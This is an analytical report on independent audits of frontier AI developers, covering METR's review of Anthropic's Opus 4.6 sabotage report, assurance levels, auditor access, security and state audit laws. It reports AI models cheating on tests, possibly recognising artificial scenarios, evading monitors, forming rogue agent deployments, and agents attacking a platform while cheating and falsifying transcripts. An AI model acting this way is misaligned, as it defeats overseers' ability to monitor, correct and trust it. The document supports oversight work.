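The auditor can check what the company says about its models against its computing records. If the records leave a large share of the chips' work unexplained, either the company has lost track of its own activities or it is hiding something, such as an unannounced training run. The auditor also examines the security of the hardware, since anyone who gains access to it may be able to reach the weights.

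Information security now has to cover AI agents as well as people. Anthropic argued that some of its existing protections against employees would also work against Claude, because it did not expect to give Claude more permissions than a single employee has unless it also added safeguards. METR mostly agreed, but noted that Claude probably has far more places to look for exploitable flaws than any one employee does.

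To examine a release decision, the auditor needs to know who made it, what evidence they had, what incentives influenced the people who wrote that evidence, and whether the company changed its rules beforehand. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" a threat actor, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may give significant help to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but someone who reads only that a model is below the threshold will not know to ask about them.

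Incident response is difficult to judge from public statements. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about three security incidents, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) listed questions that the company had not fully answered. The office asked which models and what period Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs covered, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and whether it could now affirm that there were no other incidents. An auditor with access to the runs could answer the first question directly. For the last, the auditor could at least test the review by planting known incidents and counting how many it found.

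The auditor also examines the company's written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The argument combines the company's evidence about capabilities, tendencies, security and monitoring, so a mistake in any of these areas can undermine the conclusion.

### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report

Anthropic first asked METR to review such an argument in 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) described this as a pilot of a possible future accountability process. The company's policy did not rely on the report in this case, because Anthropic had determined that the model did not cross the relevant threshold.

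On February 11, 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team its draft report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic defines sabotage as autonomous actions by an AI that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covered eight ways this could happen, such as the model doing deliberately poor safety research, hiding back doors in code, poisoning the training data of future models, or copying itself out of the company. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

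METR received the full text, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also saw a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and the company answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought all five removals were reasonable, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

For each claim, METR asked whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. Four claims applied to all eight routes to sabotage. "Dangerous goals" in the table means coherent goals that conflict with what the developer intended.

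| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals | Mostly agrees | The argument concentrated on reinforcement learning, but other stages of training could also produce such goals |
| Its alignment tests found no evidence of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6 | Agrees | Minor issues only |
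| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from those tests | Uncertain | The model may recognise that the test scenarios are artificial |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Agrees | Anthropic had not measured hidden reasoning with full elicitation |

The argument was weakest in the second and third rows. METR accepted that the tests had found nothing, but was not convinced that they would have found dangerous goals if the model had them. It already knew of some misbehaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring time horizons, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the older Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. Anthropic's case also relied on the alignment tests for three of the eight routes to sabotage, so METR only "mostly"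 agreed that the risk from those three was small.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that, within three months and with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Three of them had originally said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them, and it could not tell how much without a fuller description of the process. An auditor could investigate this by interviewing the five employees.

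Anthropic's private answers resolved some of METR's concerns. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that a basic human check had found nothing worse in that group, and METR reduced the severity of its objection. Anthropic also disclosed that an experiment on covert side tasks had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

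The non-public evidence METR lists consists of documents and answers, so METR had to take Anthropic's word for results such as the human check. METR had not yet tested whether Opus 4.6 could evade a monitor without writing down its reasoning, although preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 sometimes could. Anthropic's own evidence was also incomplete, because the company was monitoring only 10% of its own use of Claude Code, the tool through which the model writes software. METR recommended increasing this to nearly 100%.

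METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A review completed before release could not have used that evidence.

The review improved the report. METR sent its draft review on February 25, and Anthropic produced a revised report on March 3, which led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions, so readers can see which criticisms the company addressed. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it obtained only one change, a rewording of a minor point that would have revealed too much about the model's training.

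### Later reviews in 2026

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers AI automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, but found the company's evidence inadequate. On that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. Among other problems, Anthropic's staff survey was too small, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed about the risk partly because of its own tests, and partly because there were no public reports of the model automating any key field.

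By then the question was also out of date. In the updated review, METR (2026) notes that neither the report nor the review applies to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model for which Anthropic had published a separate risk report in April. It would therefore be a mistake to read the May review as a judgement on Anthropic rather than on Opus 4.6.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* avoids part of this problem by assessing companies instead of individual releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents were able to do this, whether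 they might try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to find and shut down. METR expected this to change considerably within months.

The companies could not veto this report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot know whether another company took part and then left. METR also says its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions, such as leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

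Anthropic published its August 2026 report without an outside review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, could have requested one but had not. Instead, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The model took 24 minutes. It criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported, and objected that Anthropic had removed all details of an important incident. It also revealed that senior staff had disagreed over whether to raise the company's risk rating. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. The exercise shows how quickly a reviewer with access to internal records can find omissions, although a Claude model is not an independent judge of Anthropic.

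### Which risks an audit should cover

All of these reviews dealt with catastrophic risks. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover more, and propose four categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harmful patterns that arise between people and AI. The last includes emotional dependence on a chatbot, psychosis that AI causes or worsens, and encouragement of self-harm. They found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not cover this category, while company policies and the EU's code of practice partially cover it.

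The paper tests its list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The list covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. This is less impressive than it sounds, because someone has to decide which harms are significant, and much of the dispute is about that decision. The list also leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they have handed over to AI. Discrimination has no category of its own. A biased hiring recommendation might count as unintended behaviour, but the paper's description of that category emphasises large-scale accidents.

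The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights organisation, fears that audits will neglect the harms that affect people most. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than people. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), CDT has also pointed out that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly address catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties.

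CDT also doubts that the two kinds of risk are easy to separate. When draft US guidance on the misuse of AI models excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (confident false statements), CDT (2024) objected that each was likely to play a role in understanding and managing misuse. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues more broadly that experts present risk as an objective property of models, when it depends on people's choices about what to name and measure. It argues that treating risk as a technical problem favours technical fixes over questions of rights, accountability and compensation, and so postpones action on current harms.

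The case for a narrow scope is that auditors can do a narrow job well. The Frontier Model Forum ties outside assessment to the thresholds and safeguards in developers' safety frameworks, which gives the assessor something definite to check. CDT's own *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lends this case some support by acknowledging that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. METR needed about three weeks to review an argument about one kind of risk from one model, and was still uncertain about one of the four main claims. To assess emotional dependence as well, it would have needed psychologists and data on how people use the model over months.

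However, everyday harms may not be harder to audit. The catastrophes METR considered have not happened, so it had to rely on indirect evidence such as staff surveys and artificial scenarios. Discrimination and emotional dependence already occur, and an auditor can examine complaints, compare results for different groups, or follow users over time. The greater difficulty is that much discrimination occurs when a customer uses the model, for example to rank job applicants, and the developer may never see the results. Auditors would therefore have to examine both the developer and the companies that use its models for important decisions.

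Brundage and colleagues would let individual audits specialise, as long as together they cover the whole range of risks. They would also have lead auditors bring in subcontractors with different skills. This addresses the practical argument for a narrow scope but not CDT's concern, because developers will have less reason to pay for other audits if the law requires only audits of catastrophic risk.

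## Access, time and levels of assurance

How much anyone can trust an auditor's conclusion depends on what the developer let the auditor see and for how long. Researchers usually describe access to the model itself as black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on how much of its inner workings the auditor can reach.

### What each depth of access can support

With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, still call access black-box if the tester can also read the model's written reasoning, compare several checkpoints or switch off the filters. Black-box access can support the claim that a model can do something dangerous, because one confirmed success is enough. But it cannot support the claim that a model has no backdoor, meaning a hidden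 behaviour that a particular input sets off, because the tester would have to find that input by chance among far too many possible prompts to try.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model would produce a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts. A black-box tester would need about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A grey-box tester can calculate the answer's probability almost at once by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, although only for that exact wording. Charnock and colleagues also class fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box. Such fine-tuning can support the claim that a model stays below a capability threshold even after further training on relevant examples. Grey-box access cannot show that the model was never rewarded for deceiving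 its developer, because that depends on how the developer trained it.

With white-box access, an auditor can inspect and change everything inside the model and, in the fullest versions, also examine the training data. Such access can support a claim that a model has a particular hidden goal. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in which one team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. But even complete knowledge of one model cannot support a claim that the company has no other, more dangerous model.

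The terms "grey-box" and "black-box" are not standardised. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, classify access to raw reasoning and token scores as grey-box, whereas Brundage and colleagues include both in what they call black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the access a business customer typically has, which covers logs, prompts and records of the model's actions but not its internals. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor received. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask evaluators working inside companies to disclose the nature of their access.

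Auditors also need information about the model. Charnock and colleagues grade a developer's disclosure as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For the developer's own tests, minimal disclosure might be a yes-or-no statement, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Substantial disclosure would include the methods and sample sizes, and comprehensive disclosure full reports and transcripts. Outsiders would need the transcripts to tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because the test was weak.

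### Trading access for data and computing power

Developers often refuse deep access, so it would help to know whether an auditor can make up for it in other ways. Goyal and colleagues investigated this by simulating audits with three resources: access to the model (ℓ), the number of queries (n) and computing power (p). The simulated auditor is a small neural network called a probe. It receives the information S that these resources allow and estimates the property ψ that the audit is about:

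estimate of ψ = h(S)

For each combination of resources, the researchers trained probes of several designs and recorded the best score, P(ℓ, n, p). Combinations with the same score lie on a "level curve". If one point on the curve has more access and less data than another, an auditor can replace some access with more data and get the same score.

Goyal and colleagues report measurements and do not prove any limits on what an auditor can do. They doubt that such trade-offs follow a neat formula. They do observe that a better probe might achieve more with the same resources, so P is a minimum for what is achievable. This minimum may be slightly too high, because the charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor would not know which run to pick. The method also assumes that the researcher knows the right answers and has many labelled examples to train the probe on.

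In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups. The measure was the gap between the model's average predictions:

Δ = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps between groups. Access to the internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. Sampling error helps explain this. If an auditor sends n random queries, half for each group, and the model answers yes or no, the variance of each group's average is at most 0.25 ÷ (n/2). The variance of the difference is then at most 1/n, so its standard error is at most 1/√n. With 100 queries the error could be about 10 percentage points, and reducing it to one point could take 10,000 queries. The gap can be estimated from the outputs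 alone, so the auditor mainly needs more of them.

In the second task, a simulated developer secretly ran a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Probes were scored on the probability of ranking a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. Access to the model's raw score and all its hidden layers (the intermediate steps of its calculation) raised this to about 0.69 on average. The developer passed on genuine internal data from the wrong input. A developer that also fabricated the internal data might be harder to catch.

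The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows average scores on the same scale, where 1 is perfect. The top-left figure is inferred from the reported gain of about 0.17.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to no hidden layers but thirty times as many transcripts nearly matched one with access to a single hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. For this task, a developer worried about theft could therefore show the auditor one layer and withhold the rest without weakening the audit much. How well more data makes up for missing layers depends on the model, and for Mistral, one of the four, it could fully replace them.

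These scores are for a fairly easy case, because researchers instructed the models to lie and trained the probes on the same kind of lie. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 for familiar lies but 0.67 for new kinds. Two of the probes did no better than guessing on one new kind. Training on more data generally made the probes worse at detecting new kinds of lie. An auditor looking for spontaneous deception in a frontier model may have no labelled examples of it.

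The findings are still useful in negotiations. If a developer refuses access to internals, an auditor measuring discrimination can reasonably accept more queries instead, but an auditor who needs to know whether the developer's responses are genuine should not.

### Time

Deep access is of little use to auditors who don't have time to use it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. METR had ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, half the code's figure, and AISI spent four days on GPT-6.2 Astra, a fifth of it.

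In three weeks or less, testers can usually run existing tests, try basic attacks and find obvious weaknesses. They rarely have time to design new tests, build software suited to the model or repeat a run that failed.

Developers have reasons to keep evaluations short, since longer ones take up staff time and can delay a release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the tested version is no longer close to the released one. A long test of an early checkpoint, followed by a few days of repeat tests on the final one, would reduce this mismatch but not the demand on staff.

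### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and scope into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The dates and costs in the table are their estimates from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with reasoning and token scores; filters on or off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that need expert elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems | Possible now | $300,000–$600,000 |
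| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; computing records; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware suppliers | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
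| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The two lower levels differ mainly in whose evidence the auditor relies on. At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they use company documents as a guide but draw conclusions mainly from evidence they gather themselves, for example by repeating a sample of the company's tests. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers are using. An audit at either level is unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive its auditors.

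Auditors should word their conclusions to match the level of assurance. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-3 auditor could state that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for situations where nobody is willing to trust the company, such as verifying an agreement on AI between the United States and China. Independence rules also become stricter at each level.

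They recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and want the most advanced developers to move up to AAL-2 soon. The higher levels require technology that does not yet work at the necessary scale, including reliable ways to account for all of a company's computing. The 2027 dates depend on significant investment beginning soon.

Charnock and colleagues use similar labels, AL1 to AL3, for a separate scale that describes only the access an evaluator receives. They suggest AL1, with black-box access, for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3, with white-box access, for step changes or when a release decision depends on the result. High access does not guarantee high assurance. For example, an auditor with the full weights of one model for three days would have AL3 model access but could not reach AAL-2.

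### What auditors received in 2026

No auditor appears to have rated a 2026 audit on the AAL scale, so matching audits to levels requires judgement. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report fits AAL-1 because it took about three weeks, concerned one model, and relied on Anthropic's documents and answers.

METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI came closer to AAL-2 because it examined how whole companies used and monitored AI. But the assessment lasted only from February 16 to March 16, and the companies supplied much of the evidence. It is probably best described as an unusually broad AAL-1 audit.

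METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of access terms. It covers the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the platform while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to the report, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation.

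The investigators' access improved as they worked. OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and shared the results of a broader search, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI raised the team's limit on model use from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off cybersecurity filters that had been hindering the analysis.

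The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems, but they could not search them directly. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, except for the high-level scope and terms of the investigation.

The team tested whether the transcripts were complete by taking a random sample of 100 messages that the agents had posted to one another and looking in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other auditors could use the same technique whenever a company has two separate records of the same events.

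But even complete records may be inaccurate. The agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts by making it look as though they had run a different command. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, whose errors sometimes went unnoticed for some time. The depth of evidence was typical of AAL-2, but six days spent on seven questions about one incident cannot provide that level of assurance about a company.

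The investigation also suggests that the AAL cost estimates may be too low. The team used about $400,000 in free model credits in six days, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues gave for an entire AAL-1 audit, including staff.

No audit in 2026 seems to have clearly reached AAL-2, let alone AAL-3. Evaluators who work inside companies may be the first to reach these levels. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes this model as employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, under stronger security controls than ordinary outside access. It recommends that assessments be continuous and cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, their permissions and security, and model alignment. Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, but Apollo has warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack the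 necessary access or resources. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

Much less is public about data retention, because developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator and rarely publish the terms. If a developer keeps a tester's prompts, it can learn what the test contains, and future models may do well on it because they were trained to pass it. Some services therefore offer "zero data retention", under which the developer does not store the prompts or answers. Retention by the evaluator is also a risk, because an intruder can steal stored transcripts from an unreleased model.

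### Why developers limit access

Developers most fear that someone will steal a model or learn how to copy it. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, consulted 39 experts and identified seven categories of security risk from third-party access. They include theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, stolen credentials and access that continues after the evaluation should have ended.

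Even limited access can reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who sees token probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's architecture. A typical language model calculates the scores behind these probabilities, one for each of tens of thousands of tokens, from a much shorter list of internal numbers. The scores are therefore not independent, and someone who collects enough sets of them can calculate the length of the list. This length, called the hidden dimension, is a clue to the model's size.

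Evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, even unintentionally. An evaluator's notes on how to defeat a filter would help an attacker who obtained them, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack.

Two incidents in 2026 suggest that leaks through evaluators are a realistic concern. METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker stole a key to publicly available models from a researcher's personal cloud server. The researcher had put an AI-written app behind a login page, but a flaw silently disabled the login. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR did not notice at first, partly because its evaluations normally use many tokens and partly because the credits were free.

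In May, other attackers systematically probed METR's public systems, possibly to gain access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results. An independent security researcher discovered and reported the flaw. METR found no evidence that the attackers had obtained anything non-public, but the database mistakenly included some output from sensitive models.

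METR sorts company data into four categories and keeps the two most sensitive behind information barriers: access to non-public models, and secrets such as model architectures and release dates. When a researcher's key was stolen in March, the barriers limited the damage because that researcher had no access to sensitive material. They were less effective in May because someone had put sensitive data in the wrong place. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual use of its keys.

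These incidents support strict security requirements for evaluators, but they are a weaker argument for refusing access. Developers already give sensitive access to large numbers of employees and contractors, and in the same year Anthropic's contractors obtained a key to a less protected version of an unreleased model. Giving access to a few auditors adds some risk, but it may be small in comparison.

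### How to make access safer

The simplest safeguard is to keep the model on the developer's servers and let auditors examine it through a controlled interface. The interface can provide some grey-box and white-box tools without giving anyone a copy of the weights. Auditors could still learn secrets from outputs such as token probabilities. The developer also controls what the interface returns, so auditors have to trust that the data is genuine and comes from the right model.

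Auditors can examine the most sensitive material at the developer's offices or on laptops that the developer secures and monitors. Companies considering a merger use similar arrangements, called clean rooms, to examine each other's confidential data. Developers can also create accounts that expire automatically, record everything the auditor opens, and give each team member access only to what they need. But a developer that watches an auditor's screen may learn the tests, and a team whose members each see only one part of the company may miss problems that involve several parts.

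Cryptography could in principle protect both auditors and developers. A secure enclave, which is a sealed area of a computer chip, can run an auditor's private test on a developer's private model without either side seeing the other's data. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small systems not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues note that both parties still have to be online at the same time. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, are still too inefficient for computations as large as a frontier model's.

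Another proposal is for an AI system to read material that is too sensitive to share and summarize it for the auditor. METR's analysis agents made errors, so these summaries could contain errors too, and the auditor could not check them against the original material.

Contracts can reduce some risks that technical safeguards cannot. Non-disclosure agreements, liability for breaches and professional sanctions discourage auditors from leaking or misusing secrets. They do much less to stop outside hackers, and penalties cannot make stolen weights secret again.

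Some developers will still refuse access that an auditor considers necessary. Brundage and colleagues propose a quick process for settling such disputes, with independent mediation. They want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion from any refusal the developer cannot adequately justify, as is established practice in financial auditing.

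## Laws, codes and pledges that call for outside audits

A developer that refuses to show an auditor its records usually breaks no law. By December 2026, Illinois was the only American state that had passed a law giving auditors of frontier developers a right of access. Starting in 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs.

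California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but don't require them to involve any. The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet them, partly through outside evaluation. The US government offers to test models before release. Six companies have also signed a White House accord in which they promise to hire external auditors.

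| Instrument | Who it covers | Outside check | When | Who receives the results | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; audits only for those with over $500 million in revenue | Audit of compliance with the act's framework and disclosure rules | Every year | The developer; then the state and the public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
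| California SB 53 | Same thresholds | None required; large developers disclose how far outsiders took part | At each release | The public | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models in New York | Same as California | At each release | The public | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Outside evaluation of the model, with two exceptions | Before release, with later updates | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Act in force; Code voluntary |
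| US Executive Order 14409 | Models that the government designates as "covered" | Federal testing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The federal government | None | Voluntary; details unpublished |
| White House accord | Six companies | External audit of internal safety controls | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026; no date for a report | A committee of the company's board | None | Pledge |

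Unlike the accord and the executive order, the state laws and the EU Act create duties, because an authority can penalise a company that ignores them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

A company can also turn a pledge into a legal duty by writing it into its safety framework. California requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, and New York will from January 2027 and Illinois from 2028. If a company's framework promises an annual external audit and the company skips it, California's attorney general can sue. But this gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep firm promises out of the framework, or to word them so loosely that nobody could prove a breach.

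### The annual audit in Illinois

The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) says the duty has no equivalent in California or New York.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires the company to publish and follow a safety framework, issue a report with each new model, send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore has to examine the company's conduct, including how it uses models it hasn't released. Such an audit is closer to the company-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues want than to a test of one model.

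However, the act sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The framework must describe how the developer defines its risk thresholds, responds when a model crosses them, uses third parties and protects unreleased weights, but the developer chooses the thresholds. A company could therefore pass its audit by following a lax framework, but would have deviations to explain if it set itself strict rules and occasionally broke them.

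The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The auditor must describe the methods and the kind of information reviewed. The act doesn't require a stated assurance level, but these descriptions would help readers judge how much assurance the audit provides.

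Auditors have a right to see "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of anything the company published under the act. The company may insist that the auditor read the materials on its premises and take no notes or copies. It is unclear whether "materials" includes the models themselves. An auditor who wanted to rerun a capability test would have to argue that access to the model was reasonably necessary, and the act provides no quick way to settle the matter if the company disagreed.

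Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed. Officials can ask to see the report, but the act entitles them only to a redacted version. The company must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

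The act doesn't say when the auditor must finish. A company has to "annually retain" an auditor from 2028, so on a literal reading it could hire one in December 2028 and receive the report well into 2029. By then, many of the models the auditor examined may be obsolete. In 2026, Anthropic went from Claude Mythos Preview in April to Mythos 5.2 in November.

Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. The version the Illinois Senate passed lists failure to have an audit as a separate violation. Fines depend on severity and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These amounts are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so the published report may have more influence than the fine.

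The act also requires auditors to have demonstrated competence and bars them from having a financial interest in the developer. California has gone further by creating a register of AI auditors, and Virginia is studying a licence for them, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The act requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards (California Legislature, 2025). When it releases a model, the developer must also summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used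 no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

The case for this approach is that customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the disclosures, and a developer may not want to be the only one that used no outside assessors. The duty is also easy to meet, because a system card that contains the required information counts as the report. But readers learn only what the developer chose to summarise, and no independent party has to confirm it. The ban on false or misleading statements helps, although it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

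The developer must publish its report before or at the same time as the release, so outsiders may have no time to react. A substantially modified version of an existing model needs a new report, but the developer defines "substantial" in its own framework. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

New York's law is mostly the same as California's, because the governor and legislators replaced the original RAISE Act with a text modelled on it. The governor signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Unlike California's statute, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework. It also creates an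 office in the state's financial regulator that will run the system and can write further rules, including additional reporting and publication requirements. New York could therefore demand fuller disclosure about outside evaluation without passing another law, though the power to require reports probably does not extend to requiring audits.

New York and Illinois will also require every large developer to file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's identity, offices, owners and contact details, but no safety information. New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year. A company must renew earlier if the details change materially or the model changes owner. In New York, a company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, and the Senate-passed version of the Illinois act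 sets the same amount.
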